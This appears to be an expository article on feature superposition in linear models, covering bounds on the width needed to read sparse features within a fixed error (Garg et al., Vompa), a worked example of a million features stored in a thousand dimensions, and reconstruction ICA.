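Commenters on the post made a similar objection. One argued that a network needs to store features and also read them with little interference, and reported that similar losses tried at Apollo, an AI safety research group, had always made the task unrealistically easy. Another said that scoring only the target felt like cheating. The claim that linear models don't use superposition was about reconstruction loss, and this model would do badly by that measure because neighbouring features would produce false outputs.

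The reply conceded that this setting is entirely different from the linear models of Elhage and colleagues, and that the experiment works because the target is selected. It rejected the word "cheating", arguing that real networks may well have an effective way to handle a lot of interference. The post suggests that the selection acts as a "covert non-linearity".

Part of the motivation was that cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, uses only the probability of the correct class. The comparison is loose because a softmax computes that probability from all the outputs, so a large false output still raises the loss. The experiment is a good counterexample to the idea that sharing always needs an activation function, but it doesn't apply to reconstructing all the features.

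### Every feature to within a fixed error

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) use a stricter error measure in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. They ask how many dimensions m a linear encoder and a linear decoder need for each of the n outputs to be within ε of the true value on every allowed input. The allowed inputs are all those with at most k nonzero features, each between −1 and 1.

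Sparsity enters through k, and it matters a great deal. For a fixed ε, a width of order k² log n is enough. The construction is simple:

1. Fill the encoder with random entries of +1/√m or −1/√m, so that every feature direction has length 1, and use the same directions in the decoder.
2. Make m large enough for all overlaps to be below ε/k in size. A width of slightly more than 4k² ln(n)/ε² does this with positive probability, so suitable directions exist.
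3. At most k active features can then interfere with any output, each by less than ε/k, so the total error is below ε.

For a million features, five of them active and ε = 0.5, this gives about 5,500 dimensions. A billion features would need only about 8,300, because the number of features appears inside a logarithm. Doubling the number of active features quadruples the number of dimensions needed.

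The harder half of the paper proves that no other linear method can do much better. The width m must be at least of order (k²/log k) × log(n/k), provided that ε is not too small relative to k and n. The proof uses the end-to-end matrix M, whose diagonal entries must be close to 1 and whose rank is at most m. A theorem by Alon shows that such a matrix must have high rank if its off-diagonal entries are all small. So if m is too low, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.

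Turán's theorem, which limits how many connections a network can have without containing a large group of nodes that are all connected to each other, then implies that such pairs are common, so some output must receive interference of this size from at least 2k features. At least k of those contributions have the same sign, and an input that activates only k of the features behind them makes the output wrong by more than ε.

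This covers untied models, whose directions can look very strange. Garg and colleagues construct encoders whose feature directions all have cosines of about 0.9 with one another, while the direction that reads a feature is almost at right angles to the one that writes it. They add one long vector to all the encoder directions and a second long vector to all the decoder directions. This works because only the overlaps between one feature's reading direction and another's writing direction have to be small. The construction needs vectors longer than 1, and in their proof it raises the sufficient width by a factor of up to 256.

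Adding a bias and an increasing activation function such as a ReLU after the linear readout doesn't change how the lower bound scales either. For features that are 0 or 1, the task is to separate inputs that contain a feature from inputs that don't, and an increasing function cannot reverse the order of two readings. The bound doesn't apply to compressed-sensing decoders, which need a width of only about k log(n/k).

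### Most inputs instead of all

The k² comes from the worst case, in which k overlaps all push an output in the same direction. Random overlaps usually partly cancel. Each has a typical size of 1/√m, so k of them add up to about √(k/m) instead of k/√m. Keeping the typical error below a fixed ε then requires a width proportional to k.

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, turns this into a guarantee. Fix a set of at most k active features, choose all the feature directions at random, and read each feature along its own direction. Without noise, all n outputs are within ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

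m ≥ (2k/ε²) × ln(2n/δ).

| Features | Active at once | Width sufficient for every input | Width sufficient for a fixed active set with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5 | 5,500 | 760 |
| 1 million | 10 | 22,000 | 1,500 |
| 1 million | 20 | 88,000 | 3,100 |
| 1 billion | 5 | 8,300 | 1,040 |

(All rows use ε = 0.5. The widths are sufficient, and smaller ones may work.)

The two results don't conflict, because they guarantee different things. The probability in Vompa's theorem is partly over the choice of directions, and the active set is fixed before that choice, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that one set of directions works for every combination of active features. However, if the active sets are random and independent of the directions, the average failure rate is at most 1%, so at least one fixed set of directions fails on at most 1% of inputs.

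Vompa also ran 40,000 trials for each of many settings, with 2 to 24 active features out of as many as 4,096. A Gaussian approximation of the interference predicted the failure rate closely when failures were rare. The theorem assumes uniformly random feature directions, which trained networks may not have, and Vompa calls the link to language models speculative.

There is more than one way to measure being right on most inputs. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a layer of threshold units that computes logical functions of sparse random inputs. Bringing the average number of wrong outputs close to zero can take more dimensions than getting every output right with high probability. The outputs share hidden values, so a rare bad input can make many of them wrong at once. Such inputs raise the average number of errors but hardly affect the chance of getting every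 output right.

### A million features in a thousand dimensions

These results and the earlier bounds on squared error are both correct, even though the bounds show that a linear model does very badly with many more features than dimensions. One example satisfies both.

Suppose a linear model stores a million features in 1,000 dimensions along random directions of length 1, and reads each feature along its own direction. Two directions typically overlap by 1/√1,000, or about 0.03. If one feature is active with value 1, its own output is exactly 1 and every other output is off by about 0.03. Each error is small, but there are almost a million of them, and their squares add up to about 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000. The total squared error is therefore about 1,000 times the squared signal.

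With five active features, the interference on each output has a standard deviation of about 0.07. Vompa's bound gives a chance of less than 3 in 100,000 that any of the million outputs is off by 0.5 or more. Thresholding the outputs at 0.5 would therefore almost always identify exactly which five features are active, even though the total squared error is about 5,000 and the squared signal is 5.

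Minimising squared error leads to a very different model. As before, this model shrinks its outputs, here to about a thousandth of their value, so an active feature is output as roughly 0.001 instead of 1 and fails the fixed-error test.

The example also shows how sparsity matters when the covariance stays fixed. If the features are scaled to variance 1, as with sparse signs, the interference on each output has a standard deviation of about 32 at every p. The active values are only ±1 at p = 1, too small to make out against the interference, but they are ±447 at p = 0.000005, which makes five of the million features active on average, and are then well above it. The average squared error is the same in both cases, but a fixed tolerance for error relative to the active value distinguishes them.

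The worst-case guarantee covers only inputs with at most k active features, but when features are independent, any number can be active by chance. Shi and colleagues also caution that the worst-case bound gives little information about average accuracy under a particular distribution of features.

### Penalising the hidden activations

Sparsity can also affect the loss through a term separate from the reconstruction error. *ICA with Reconstruction Cost for Efficient Overcomplete Feature Learning*, by Le, Karpenko and colleagues, introduced reconstruction ICA, which trains a tied linear autoencoder on squared error plus a penalty of log(cosh(h)), a smooth version of |h|, on each hidden value h. The encoder and decoder are still linear, but the average of |h| depends on the whole distribution of h, not only on its variance.

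In the example of two sparse signs, the dedicated code and the scaled shared code have the same squared error, so even a small activation penalty can determine which has the lower loss. If the penalty is the absolute value of h, its average is √p for the dedicated code, where h = x_1, and √p(2 − p)/√2 for the shared code, where h = (x_1 − x_2)/√2. The dedicated code has the lower penalty when p is below 2 − √2, or about 0.59. At p = 0.01, the shared code's penalty is 41% higher. At p = 1 it is 29% lower, because the difference of two dense signs is 0 half of the time and so is sparser than either sign. An activation penalty therefore discourages sharing in a linear model when features are sparse, which is the opposite of what a ReLU at the output does.

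The name comes from independent component analysis (ICA), a method for separating mixed signals into independent sources. According to *Free Component Analysis* (2019), replacing the variance that PCA maximises with the fourth cumulant, which is κ − 3 for a variable with mean 0 and variance 1, gives ICA. Le and colleagues prove that for whitened data, with no more hidden units than inputs, their method becomes ordinary ICA as the weight on reconstruction goes to infinity. The reconstruction term then only forces the encoder's rows to be orthonormal. All such encoders reconstruct equally well, so the penalty determines which one is selected.

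Ordinary ICA learned noisy patterns from 20,000 patches of natural images, each 16 × 16 pixels, both when the patches were raw and when they were approximately whitened. Reconstruction ICA learned structured patterns from the same patches, and its hidden values had higher kurtosis.
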